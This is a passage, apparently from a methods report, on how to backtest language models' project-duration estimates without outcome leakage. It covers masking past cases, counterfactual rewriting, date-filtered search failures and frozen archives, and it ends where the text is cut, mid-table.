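In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Asking for estimates at different points does not explain why the two studies' results differ. In a pilot test, Lin and colleagues asked at the start of the task for a single estimate of the total number of tokens, and all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated. The choice of models may matter, since no model appears in both studies.

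A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Garikaparthi argues that models know from their training text how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, so they predict minutes for work that takes seconds. Tokens have no comparable human figure. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found in a preliminary study that Fable 5 and Sol expected a skilled professional to take three to four times as long as they would. The agents therefore make some allowance for their speed, though perhaps not enough. Asking the same agent to predict both minutes and tokens on the same tasks would test this explanation directly, but neither study did so.

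If models overestimate runtime because they misjudge their own speed, those overestimates are weak evidence about plans that people will carry out. An agent may expect to spend 15 minutes on a six-minute task and still underestimate how long a county will take to replace its records system. The simulated warehouse is a closer parallel, because its budgets are in dollars, weeks and storage space, which do not depend on how fast the model runs. The models underestimated those budgets more often than they overestimated them. But the simulation has only 12 rounds of decisions and no real suppliers, staff or old records to cause delays.

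## Anonymizing and rewriting past cases

For a project as long as the county's, a tester usually has to use older cases, whose outcomes the model may have memorized. Anonymization removes the details that connect a case to its memorized outcome, but does not erase that outcome from the model. Counterfactual rewriting changes facts in the case so that the memorized outcome no longer fits.

### Masking a case and testing the mask

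Anonymization works best as a loop, because it is hard to know in advance which details will identify a case. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a loop devised by Engelberg and colleagues to transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. A language model first replaces identifying details with placeholders, and a second model tries to name the company and the date. If the second model succeeds, the first paraphrases the text and the second tries again. If it succeeds again, a new round begins with stricter masking. The loop stops when the second model fails, or after three rounds even if the company is still recognizable.

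Wu and colleagues compared this loop with a single pass of software that finds names, dates and figures and replaces them with labels such as "ORG_1". GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of transcripts after the single pass, but in 9% after the loop. The single pass had replaced about 19% of the text and the loop about 12%. These two shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that which details are masked matters more than how much text is masked.

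Details that look harmless on their own can identify a case in combination. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives the example of an earnings call that the chip maker AMD held in January 2015. Even without the names of the company and its executives, many language models can identify the call from an event called "Financial Analyst Day", the date 6 May and the location, New York. Greve and Sablica call such details quasi-identifiers. They swap some of them, instead of deleting them, with details of the same kind from a similar passage in another company's call, so AMD's analyst day might move to Texas in late March. They report that swapping made it much harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies.

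Swapping is riskier for plans because if two projects exchange budgets but keep their outcomes, both cases become false. A tester should therefore swap only details that don't affect time or cost. The method also assumes that only combinations of names, dates, places and similar details can identify a document, but an unusual project may be recognizable from a plain description of the work.

### Which details gave founders away

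The most detailed re-identification tests come from venture capital. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 profiles of company founders and tests whether models can predict a company's success from its founder's education and earlier jobs. Success means a sale or stock market listing at more than $500 million, or raising more than that from investors. Most of the companies started between 2010 and 2018, so a model could have learned many of the outcomes in training.

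Chen and colleagues removed all dates and the names of people, companies and places. They replaced each university with its position in the QS world ranking, gave the length of each job as a range, and merged 314 industry labels into 61 groups, each with at least ten founders. They kept a change only if it made the founders harder for models to identify and the profile still held the information needed for a prediction. They also dropped every founder whom a model had identified at least twice.

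In the main test, two models had to name 300 successful founders and guess when unsure. Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, while DeepSeek-R1 could use only its memory.

| Format of the profile | Identified with search | Identified without search |
|---|---|---|
| Only the founder's name hidden | 77.0% | 17.2% |
| Names of institutions removed, past company sales and listings added | 18.3% | 1.2% |
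| University ranking added as a range | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| University ranking added as an exact position | 12.7% | not reported |
| Final format, with exact ranking and job lengths as ranges | 15.1% | 1.3% |

The share of founders identified fell by about 80% with search and by 92% without it, so the abstract's figure of more than 90% is true only without search. Nearly all the improvement came with the first anonymized format. The later formats differ by only a few points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 300 founders.

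In early experiments, founders could be identified from the names of companies and universities, exact dates, and the sums involved in funding rounds, sales and listings. One profile contained no names, but it listed a job at a "consumer genomics unicorn" with an exit worth over $3 billion and another at a start-up in a specialized branch of DNA testing. OpenAI's o3 searched the web and named the founder in under two minutes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exceptionally large exit.

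The rate without search applies to a backtest in which the model has no search tool, although another model may have memorized more than DeepSeek-R1. In a later check on 300 founders from one part of the dataset, o3 identified 4.3%. A model that can't name a case may still have a vague memory of it that affects the estimate.

Small-scale experiments suggested that models are about three times less likely to identify unsuccessful founders than successful ones. Recognition is therefore related to the outcome, and the same is probably true of projects, where notorious overruns are easier to recognize. Dropping every recognized case makes the sample less representative. In the earlier example of ten projects, two of them notorious overruns, the average log error of the honest estimates corresponds to a shortfall of 17%. Without the two overruns the shortfall is 10%, so removing the cases most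 likely to leak also makes the model look more realistic.

### The records system behind a mask

In the county's documents, some details identify the project but hardly affect the estimate, and these are easy to remove. Others do both. The table adds a few invented details to the example:

| Detail in the documents | Use for identification | Use for the estimate | Masked version |
|---|---|---|---|
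| Names of the county and its officials | High | Low | "a county government" |
| Name of the supplier | High | Its track record matters | "a supplier that has built two similar systems" |
| Start on 1 January 2022 | High in combination | Prices and labour shortages matter | "the early 2020s" |
| Budget of $14,350,000 | High, because the figure is exact | The scale matters | "$10 million to $20 million" |
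| Twelve offices | Some in combination | High | "10 to 15 offices" |
| Land records damaged in a courthouse fire in 1874 | High | Old, damaged records take longer to move | "paper records over a century old, some of them damaged" |

Suppose the tester at first removes only the names and the start date. A model with a search tool identifies the project from the courthouse fire and confirms the match with the budget. The tester then makes both details vaguer and paraphrases sentences copied from the contract, because a search engine could find the exact wording. In the next test, the model names the wrong county. The tester should repeat the test several times and include the model that will make the estimates, because its memory of the case could affect them.

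The masked version must not add later information. For example, if the tester looks up the supplier's track record in October 2026, the record will include projects that failed after January 2022.

If a model is told that a project began in January 2022, it can use information from its training data about prices and labour shortages over the next two years, even if it can't identify the county. Giving the start date only as "the early 2020s" makes this harder, but it also prevents the model from using what a planner would have known about conditions in January 2022.

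### When hiding a name improves the score

If leakage were the only thing that masking affected, scores should get worse after masking. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found the opposite. They asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated buying after good news and selling after bad. They then replaced the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test. The returns are daily averages in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

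| Headlines | Period | With names | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Up to the training cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Up to the training cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing the next day's return can only help, so something else must have hurt performance more than leakage improved it. They attribute the harm to a distraction effect, in which general information about a company from the model's training data interferes with its assessment of the news. The effect was clearest for the Thomson Reuters headlines, which cover larger companies that would appear more often in the training data.

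One of their examples suggests another explanation. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, the model judged the headline bad for Allergan when it included the company's name and good when the name was removed. The shares rose by 6%, but the deal collapsed six months later. If the model remembered the collapse, leaked knowledge caused the error, and the assumption that leakage can only help is wrong. The results after the cutoff can't involve leakage, but neither difference in those results is significant at the 5% level.

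The same could happen with plans. A model might give a more pessimistic estimate for a county known for wasting money than for an anonymous one with the same documents, and a more optimistic one for a famous supplier. Masking the names would change both estimates even if the model had never read how the projects ended.

### Information lost in masking

Masking can also remove information that a model would have used legitimately. To measure this loss separately from leakage, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 transcripts from after October 2023, the documented training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model how likely S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within twelve months, and compared its answers with what happened.

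The model predicted downgrades best from the original transcripts. When its score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 4.7 points after the single pass and 4.9 after the loop. The masked scores added nothing detectable once Wu and colleagues controlled for the score from the original text. Masking thus weakened the signal by about a fifth, even though the model should not have known any of the outcomes.

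They then restored one kind of detail at a time to the transcripts from the single pass. Restoring only figures and dates, or only the names of people and organizations, raised the 4.7 points to 5.8, while restoring only places raised them to 4.9. This is awkward for testers, because names, dates and sums of money also identified founders.

Names and numbers help a model interpret the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing that it will lay off 10,000 employees. This suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company, and masking makes the two announcements identical. Wu and colleagues also asked the model to quote evidence for its ratings. They attributed roughly three fifths of the accuracy lost after masking to the model rating the same passage differently, and the rest to the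 model losing evidence or citing other passages.

Masking also made the model more pessimistic. After the single pass, its average risk ratings for companies' cash flow, debt, financial policy and liquidity rose by three to four percentage points. If masking project descriptions has the same effect, which nobody seems to have tested, time estimates would get longer. For the county, an increase from 18 to 21 months would halve the squared log error. Masking would then make an optimistic model look more realistic even if there had been no leakage.

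A tester can look for the cases that masking affects most without knowing their outcomes. Wu and colleagues define an anonymization gap for each document:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

R is the score from the original text and A the score from the masked text, both standardized, and ρ is the correlation between them, about 0.90 in their data. Dividing by ρ accounts for the general weakening of the signal, so the gap identifies documents that masking changed unusually. Where the gap was one standard deviation above average, the masked score's link to downgrades was 37% weaker after the single pass and 24% weaker after the loop. In a backtest of old projects, however, a large gap could also mean that masking had removed a leaked outcome.

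### Separating leakage from the other effects of masking

According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg and colleagues interpret the difference between original and masked scores as an upper bound on leakage. The difference can be larger than the leakage because masking also removes useful information, but it can be smaller if the names distract the model. For example, if leaked outcomes improve the original score by 0.05 and distraction worsens it by 0.03, removing the names worsens the score by only 0.02, less than half of the leakage.

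A better approach is to mask cases from before and after the training cutoff in the same way. Distraction and lost information should affect both groups, but only the older cases can contain leaked outcomes:

leakage = benefit of names before the cutoff − benefit of names after the cutoff

In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini monthly financial data and news summaries for 300 healthcare companies. They asked it to predict each company's rank by return over the next twelve months. They sent every case twice, once with the company's name, the date and drug codes, and once without them. In both prompts, they told the model not to use outside knowledge.

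The identifying details raised the correlation between predicted and actual twelve-month rankings by 0.025 before the cutoff, but by only 0.008 after it. When Fu and colleagues compared the same predictions with three-month returns, the gains were 0.013 and 0.001. The difference between the periods is statistically significant for three months (t = 2.5) but not for twelve (t = 1.7). The data covered only five to ten months after the cutoff, and some of the returns counted as post-cutoff began before it. The result is still a sign that the model recalled outcomes despite the instruction.

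For plans, the comparison is fair only if the older projects are as short as those from after the cutoff, and a comparison of short projects is weak evidence about leakage in projects as long as the county's. The masking must also do the same amount of damage in both groups, so the tester should use the same placeholders and ranges throughout.

### Changing a cause of the outcome

A tester can also leave the case recognizable and change a fact that affected its outcome. For the records system, the tester might give the supplier long experience of moving old records, or double the size of the team. A model that bases its estimate on the description should predict a shorter project, while one that recalls the 30 months should not change its answer. This test differs from the earlier question about the Tokyo Olympics, which kept the facts the same and required the model to ignore a later event.

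In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to repair reading tests in which a model answers questions about a long text. They first looked for questions a model could answer from memory. They counted a question as leaked if the model answered it correctly without the text, failed when they reworded it, or still gave the original answer after they changed the question to make that answer wrong. On HotpotQA, one of the four tests, GPT-4o answered 41% of the questions without seeing the text.

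A language model then located the passage that contained the answer and wrote several versions that contradicted it, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars". Fang and colleagues chose the version with the highest value of

PPL(question) − PPL(question given the rewritten passage)

PPL stands for perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. They interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of what the model remembers. But as written, the formula favours the passage that makes the question most predictable, which seems closer to measuring relevance than contradiction.

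On the rewritten HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct answers dropped from 0.69 to 0.45 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.71 to 0.42. When Fang and colleagues instead had a model make up a random alternative answer and change the passage to match, GPT-4o scored 0.49 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.50. Across the ten models tested, the average fell from 0.60 to 0.45 with random rewrites and to 0.41 with selected ones. Random rewrites therefore produced about three quarters of the drop seen with selected rewrites.

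Leakage also may not explain the whole drop. A model may reject "Mars" as an error, or the rewritten passage may no longer agree with the rest of the text. On another test, MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.23 to 0.33 after rewriting, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.51 to 0.39. Rewriting evidently changes how difficult the questions are and how useful memory is.

### Trading agents that did not change their minds

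Predictions are closer to plan estimates than reading tests are. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five trading agents based on GPT-4o on ten well-known American stocks, with 30 important dates per stock between January 2022 and June 2023, before the model's cutoff. They removed or changed news such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered financial indicators. They then measured how the agents responded in three ways:

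| Measure | Definition | Range across the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction consistency | Share of predictions that stayed the same | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Confidence invariance | 1 minus the average change in confidence, for unchanged predictions | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Input dependency | Average distance between the predicted probabilities before and after the change (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | 0.28 to 0.38 |

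Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were reciting memorized patterns, but other habits would also explain the results. For example, an agent that recommended buying every stock regardless of the news would have a consistency of 1 without remembering anything. The published averages also combine all kinds of changes, including some that may not have called for a different prediction, such as a change to an unimportant indicator.

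The main thing missing is a comparison with dates after the cutoff. If the agents had ignored changes just as often for those dates, memory could not have been the reason.

Low consistency does not prove good judgment either, because a program that traded at random would also change its decisions often. In FactFin, a system built by Li, Zeng and colleagues, the model writes a trading program instead of making each decision. FactFin's consistency was between 0.24 and 0.34, but a low value is expected because the system selects programs partly for low consistency.

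### Scoring a project that never happened

The main objection to rewriting is that nobody knows how a rewritten project would have turned out. The county's system took 30 months with the supplier it had, and no record shows how long it would have taken with a more experienced one. Fang and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because the rewritten passage contained the new answer. A rewritten plan does not include how long the project would take, so researchers can use it to test whether an estimate depends on memory but not whether the estimate is accurate. A model's estimates might change sensibly with every rewrite and still be half the time each project would take.

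This objection does not apply to rewrites that leave the outcome intact. If the tester changes the county's name, rewords the contract or reorders the sections, the 30 months still stand. Two scores are then available for each project:

change in estimate = ln(new estimate / original estimate)

change in accuracy = |ln(new estimate / 30)| − |ln(original estimate / 30)|

Both scores should be close to zero. If the original estimate was 28 months and the rewritten description produces 18, the first score is −0.44 and the second is 0.44, because the entire change moved the estimate away from the outcome. That pattern across many projects would suggest that the original descriptions had triggered memories, provided the tester had also ruled out lost information as the cause.

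When Fang and colleagues reworded the questions on one test without changing their meaning, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 0.33, while that of Phi-4, another small model, rose by 0.17. A tester therefore needs several rewordings of each description, as well as repeated answers to the original to learn how much the estimates vary without any rewording.

Rewrites that should change the outcome need a different score, because the rewritten case has no real outcome to compare with the estimate. The simplest score is the share of estimates that move in the expected direction. People who know such projects should decide that direction before they see any estimates. The direction is usually clear for a smaller team or a less experienced supplier, but adding staff late in a project may slow it down at first. Testers should avoid changes whose effect is disputed.

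The size of the change could say more, at least in theory. Suppose a rewrite would multiply the honest estimate by r, while the memory stays the same. In the convex-pull formula for durations, the part that comes from memory then cancels out, which leaves, for an extraction weight w,

ln(new estimate / original estimate) = (1 − w)·ln(r)

If halving the team would raise the county's honest estimate from 18 to 27 months, r is 1.5. With w = 0.5, the stated estimate would rise only from about 23 to 28 months, or by 22% instead of 50%. The tester could find r by making the same change to similar projects that the model can't know, such as invented projects or those from after the cutoff, and then solve for w. These projects would also provide the comparison missing from *Profit Mirage*, because a model that ignores team size everywhere would ignore it there too.

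Nobody appears to have tried this on plans, and the calculation fails if the rewrite stops the model from recognizing the project. For example, suppose a larger team would lower the honest estimate from 18 to 12 months. If the model still recognized the project and its memory still applied, the stated estimate should fall from about 23 months to 19. If the model no longer recognized the project, the stated estimate would fall to 12. That is a drop of about 11 months, compared with 6 for the honest estimate, so the formula would give a negative w. Making changes in both directions helps expose this problem.

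The tester also has to adjust the rest of the plan to fit the change. If the tester halves the team but leaves the salary budget unchanged, the model may respond to the contradiction rather than to the smaller team. The altered team should also be one that a county might have hired, since a model could treat a team of two for twelve offices as a typing error and answer from memory.

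## Keeping later information out of search and retrieval

A search tool needs its own controls against leakage. Even if a model's weights contain nothing about how the county's project went, a web search in October 2026 can still return the announcement that the records system is live.

The tester could switch the search tool off, but the test would then differ from real use, where a planning assistant can look up how long similar projects took. The outside view depends on that information. Search also has a large effect on accuracy. In *ForecastGym*, a benchmark of prediction-market questions, every model did better with search results, and without them no model beat a constant forecast of 50%.

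### How date filters fail

The usual control is a date filter, which limits search results to pages dated before the as-of date. The search engine gives each page a single date, partly by guesswork, and the text on the page may be much newer.

Many pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, give the example of a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. With the filter set to November 2021, the search still returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, point to the Yahoo Finance page of a company's past share prices, which keeps its old address and date while new prices are added to its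 table. A supplier's customer list dated 2019 could be just as misleading if it was later updated to include the county among the customers whose systems are live.

Even if nobody has changed an article, other material on its page can leak the outcome. For the missile question, the filter also returned a harmless article from 2016, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues say that comments and advertisements can also leak outcomes.

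Some pages carry the wrong date. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that gave its last update as 2020, although its text said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Many other pages have no date. In *ForecastGym*, only 36.8% of the stored documents had one, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day the researchers retrieved the page, typically because a preview carried the date of the coming event. Testers can't tell which undated pages are new, but dropping them all would remove most of the evidence.

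A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war. If a 2023 list of counties using the supplier's system left out this county, a model could infer that the project was late.

Later events can affect how a search engine ranks pages, even when every page predates those events. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They suspect that later events caused this ranking but can't prove it. In the county's case, a search for older articles about records systems might rank this supplier first because its later troubles had drawn attention to it.

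### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date-filtered searches leak later information. They took 393 Metaculus questions with outcomes between 2021 and 2025 and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They then gave gpt-oss-120b the answers and had it grade each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after that day) to 4 (the answer itself).

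| Finding | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least a weak hint on some page | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least a strong hint on some page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer itself on some page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On a sample of 134 pages, the model's grades matched those of human readers 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021 or 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025. If the same holds for projects, almost half the pages from a filtered search for the county's project, with its as-of date of 1 January 2022, could contain later information.

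They then tested how much the leaks improve forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages. The questions opened after the model's training cutoff, so the improvement came from the pages, not its weights.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
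|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, strong hints and answers | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong hints and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The model scored 0.24 with clean documents, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. Judging by the medians, the probability it gave to the actual outcome of a typical question rose from about 68% to 88%.

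This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary backtest. Every question had a page that stated the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally come with them. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

A test in *ForecastGym* used search results as they came, clean and leaking pages together, and still found large effects. The researchers took 60 questions that had been settled and repeated two of the original searches for each, using the date filters of three commercial search services. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the results:

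| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered search afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered search afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered search afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

Exa's filter removed every result with a late date but let through the 61% of results that had no date. The 10% for the saved results is mostly information that was already public and false alarms by the model that checked for leaks. Tavily and Exa scored significantly better than the saved results, but Serper did not.

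### Three replacements for a date filter

*Hindcast* replaces the web with a frozen archive of Reddit posts. Chai and colleagues keep live search but use a language model to remove later content before it reaches the forecasting model. *ForecastGym* saves search results while questions are still open and reuses them once the outcomes are known.

| Method | What goes in | What it blocks | What is lost |
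|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindcast* | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 | Anything written after the as-of date | Anything outside 20 Reddit forums, and posts that drew little attention |
| Chai and colleagues | Whatever a live search finds today | Content that shows a later date or reveals the answer | Pages that no longer exist, and some early pages that pointed to the outcome |
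| *ForecastGym* | Results from four search services, saved every two days | Anything published after the search | Anything the saved searches missed |

Reddit suits a frozen archive because each post has an exact creation time and the monthly copies never change. In *Hindcast*, the database compares that time with the as-of date on every request, so the model can't retrieve later posts by rewording a search. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, with the largest improvement for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179.

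The archive made forecasts worse when it contained little but speculation. Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would reach number one, and few songs do. Without the archive, the models usually gave the right answer, but with it they often took fans' enthusiasm as evidence of success. Press releases about a new records system could mislead a model in the same way if the archive held few other documents about the project.

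The researchers also kept only questions for which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, so the evidence was more reliable than anyone could have known at the time. A tester would make the same mistake by keeping only projects whose early documents contained signs of their later overruns.

Chai and colleagues give their filter the question, the as-of date and the actual answer. When they switched it on, the scores of five models on 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4 dropped from 64 to 33. The filter evidently removed much leaked information, but the drop doesn't show how much it missed or how much legitimate evidence it removed. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it makes both errors.

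A filter that is given the outcome can distort a test of a model's optimism. Suppose that in December 2021 one consultant expected the county's system to take 15 months and another expected 30. The filter might remove the 30-month forecast because it matches the outcome and keep the 15-month one. The model would then look more optimistic than if it had seen both forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the filter withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement.

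Chai and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between scores with the filter and scores on live questions. But the 11 data points come from only five forecasting methods, and the correlation would be just as high if leakage had raised every filtered score by the same amount.

Saving search results in advance avoids having to date pages, because anything a search returns on a given day must already exist. It also preserves the results' original ranking. For the 150 questions in *ForecastGym*, the searches cost about $130 over two weeks. But the models can't run new searches, and the choice of search service affects the result. Switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, compared with a gap of 0.027 between the best and worst of the four main models.

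For a plan estimate, the tester needs only one set of searches, made on the day the project starts. Probably nobody saved the search results for the county's project in January 2022, so this method is better suited to projects starting now.

For older projects, a frozen archive is more practical, and it can cover much more than Reddit. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) releases 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources to the model day by day. The researchers chose stored articles after finding faults in search services' date filters. They also blocked web access through the command line, since a model that can run commands could otherwise download a page without using the search tool.

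### How much leakage remains after a review

Wang and colleagues compared an archive with live search on the same 287 questions. All the questions had an as-of date of 1 July 2026, which was after the stated or estimated training cutoffs of the eight models tested. The archive held about 20 million news pages captured before that date and the last prior version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. For live search, a language model reviewed each page without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 results because they contained later information or their timing remained unclear.

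They report accuracy as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The averages for the eight models were:

| Information available | Average Brier Index |
|---|---|
| No search | 53.0 |
| Archive only | 55.7 |
| Reviewed web search only | 56.5 |
| Both | 56.4 |

On the 233 questions that every model answered in all four settings, reviewed web search outperformed the archive by 0.92 points (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77). This is a difference of about 0.008 in the Brier score, much smaller than the 0.134 improvement that El Lahib and colleagues produced with strongly leaking pages.

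Wang and colleagues reason that the archive can't leak, so any leakage that got past the review accounts for at most this small lead. This is plausible, but the lead is not a strict upper limit, because the reviewer also withheld some legitimate pages, and losing them could have offset some of the benefit of leaked ones. The lead is also an average across subjects. On health questions, web search led by 3.9 points, probably because it reached pages from companies and regulators that the news archive lacked, but leakage confined to those pages would have produced the same pattern.

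As a further check, the same reviewing model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more effort and found later information on only 14 (0.5%) that it had passed the first time. But the most active model's searches returned about 250 reviewed results per question, so on average roughly one of them would have contained later information that the reviewer missed. Much of that information may have been irrelevant to the question.

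The result is hard to apply to old projects. Wang and colleagues tested the models within a few months of the as-of date, which left most pages little time to change. The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo found more later information for older as-of dates, so a reviewer would have much more to catch for a project that started in January 2022.

### When the archive is too thin

One objection to archives is that they make a model look worse than it would be in use. A planner in January 2022 could have searched the whole web, but the model in the backtest can read only the pages an archive saved.

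The comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this concern. Overall, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the gain from using the archive and web search together. But in technology, health and culture, it raised the Brier Index by only about 1.7 to 3.5 points, against 4.0 to 6.3 with web search added. Questions in these fields often ask whether an announced event, such as a drug approval or a film opening, will happen as planned. Project plans raise the same kind of question, so a news archive may contain too little information for them as well.

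*ForecastGym* examined forecasts that were clearly worse than the market's and used a language model to identify what had gone wrong. That model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasting models had missed as to information they had misread.

A thin archive can also make a model look more realistic about a schedule by leaving out a misleading source. One of Wang and colleagues' questions asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight called Gaganyaan G1 by 15 September 2026. It did not. Every model put the chance of a launch at 40% or less when it had only the archive, but four models put it at 50% to 75% when they had only reviewed web search. Two of those four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media and was missing from the archive, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end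 of 2026 or later.

Paleka and colleagues describe a similar effect when a filter discards updated pages. Suppose that in December 2021 a newspaper repeated the county's promise to finish in 12 months and later added a note about the delay. The filter would discard the whole article because of the note, so the model would never read a promise that might have made its estimate too optimistic.

A tester could use projects that are starting now to measure how much a thin archive changes a model's estimates, and in which direction. The model would estimate each project twice, once with live search and once with an archive built by the rules used for the older projects. The tester would not need to wait for the outcomes, because the test only compares the two sets of estimates.

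### An archive for the county's project

The tester should fill the records system with the documents that a well-informed planner could have read before 1 January 2022. The relevant date is when that version of the text became available, which may be later than the date printed on it. The best evidence of that date is a copy that someone stored at the time.

| Document | How to date it | What to do |
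|---|---|---|
| Scope, budget, staffing plan and supplier contract | Filing date or version history | Store the last version filed before 1 January 2022 |
| News articles | Day on which a web archive captured the page | Store copies captured before that date |
| Wikipedia articles | Time of each revision | Store the last revision before that date |
| Reports on similar projects | Publication date, confirmed by a copy stored at the time | Store those published before that date |
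| Contract amendments and later budgets | Filing date | Exclude |
| The project's completion report and audits, and the supplier's account of its success | Publication date | Exclude |

The archive should include reports on similar projects, including those that ran late, because the outside view is based on their outcomes. But if a similar project ended in 2021 and its report came out in 2023, the tester should leave the report out, because a planner at the start of 2022 could not have read it.

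The county's completion report must stay out because it gives the actual duration of 30 months. The tester shouldn't copy the original plan from it either, since it may present a revised plan as the original. If the county extended its schedule to 24 months in 2023, the report might give 24 months as the planned duration and make the planners look more realistic than they were. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar problem in financial data. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original figures.

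An audit published before the system went live can still leak the outcome, because it concentrates on the risk that turned out to matter, as a description written with hindsight would. Deleting the dates and durations wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

A later encyclopedia entry might mention the supplier's delays in several counties, and the model could infer the outcome from that. If the entry did not exist in January 2022, the tester should not write a shortened version, since the supplier may have an entry only because its projects went wrong. The tester should choose encyclopedia articles by looking up the names and subjects in the county's original documents, not by what became important later.

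The search function should also contain no later information. Wang and colleagues rank documents with BM25, a method based on how often the search terms occur, and calculate all the word statistics from the archive itself. Many newer search tools use an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that they can be compared by meaning. An embedding model trained on recent text may associate the supplier's name with failure. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word-based ranking or an older embedding model, but warn that either may find much less of the information the language model needs.

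During the test, the model should have no other access to the web. The tester should also check what the surrounding software adds to the prompt. The coding tool that Wang and colleagues used to run OpenAI's models added the date of the test. From that date, a model could work out that the county's project was already over, which is one way the choice of cases leaks information.

Before using the archive, the tester can ask another model to search it for the date the records system went live. If that model can cite a stored document that gives the actual date or reports a delay after work started, the archive contains later text.

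## How leakage distorts comparisons between debiasing methods

A debiasing method is a prompt or procedure meant to make plan estimates less optimistic, such as a premortem or an outside-view prompt. To compare methods in a backtest, a tester runs each one with the same model on the same past projects. Leakage can still help some methods more than others, because a prompt can change how much the model uses its memory of how those projects turned out. The best score may then go to the prompt that draws out the most memory, even if another prompt makes plans more realistic.

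In the convex-pull model, leakage shrinks a log error by the factor 1 − w. If a method's estimates would fall short by β log units without leakage, the backtest shows a shortfall of

(1 − w)·β

Both β and w may vary between methods, but the tester sees only their product. Zhang and Stadie define w for one fixed way of asking the model for a forecast, so giving each prompt its own w goes beyond what they tested.

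### How the better method can lose

Suppose a tester tries three prompts on projects like the county's records system, which took 30 months. All the values are invented:

| Prompt | Honest shortfall (β) | Honest estimate | w | Shortfall in the backtest | Estimate in the backtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
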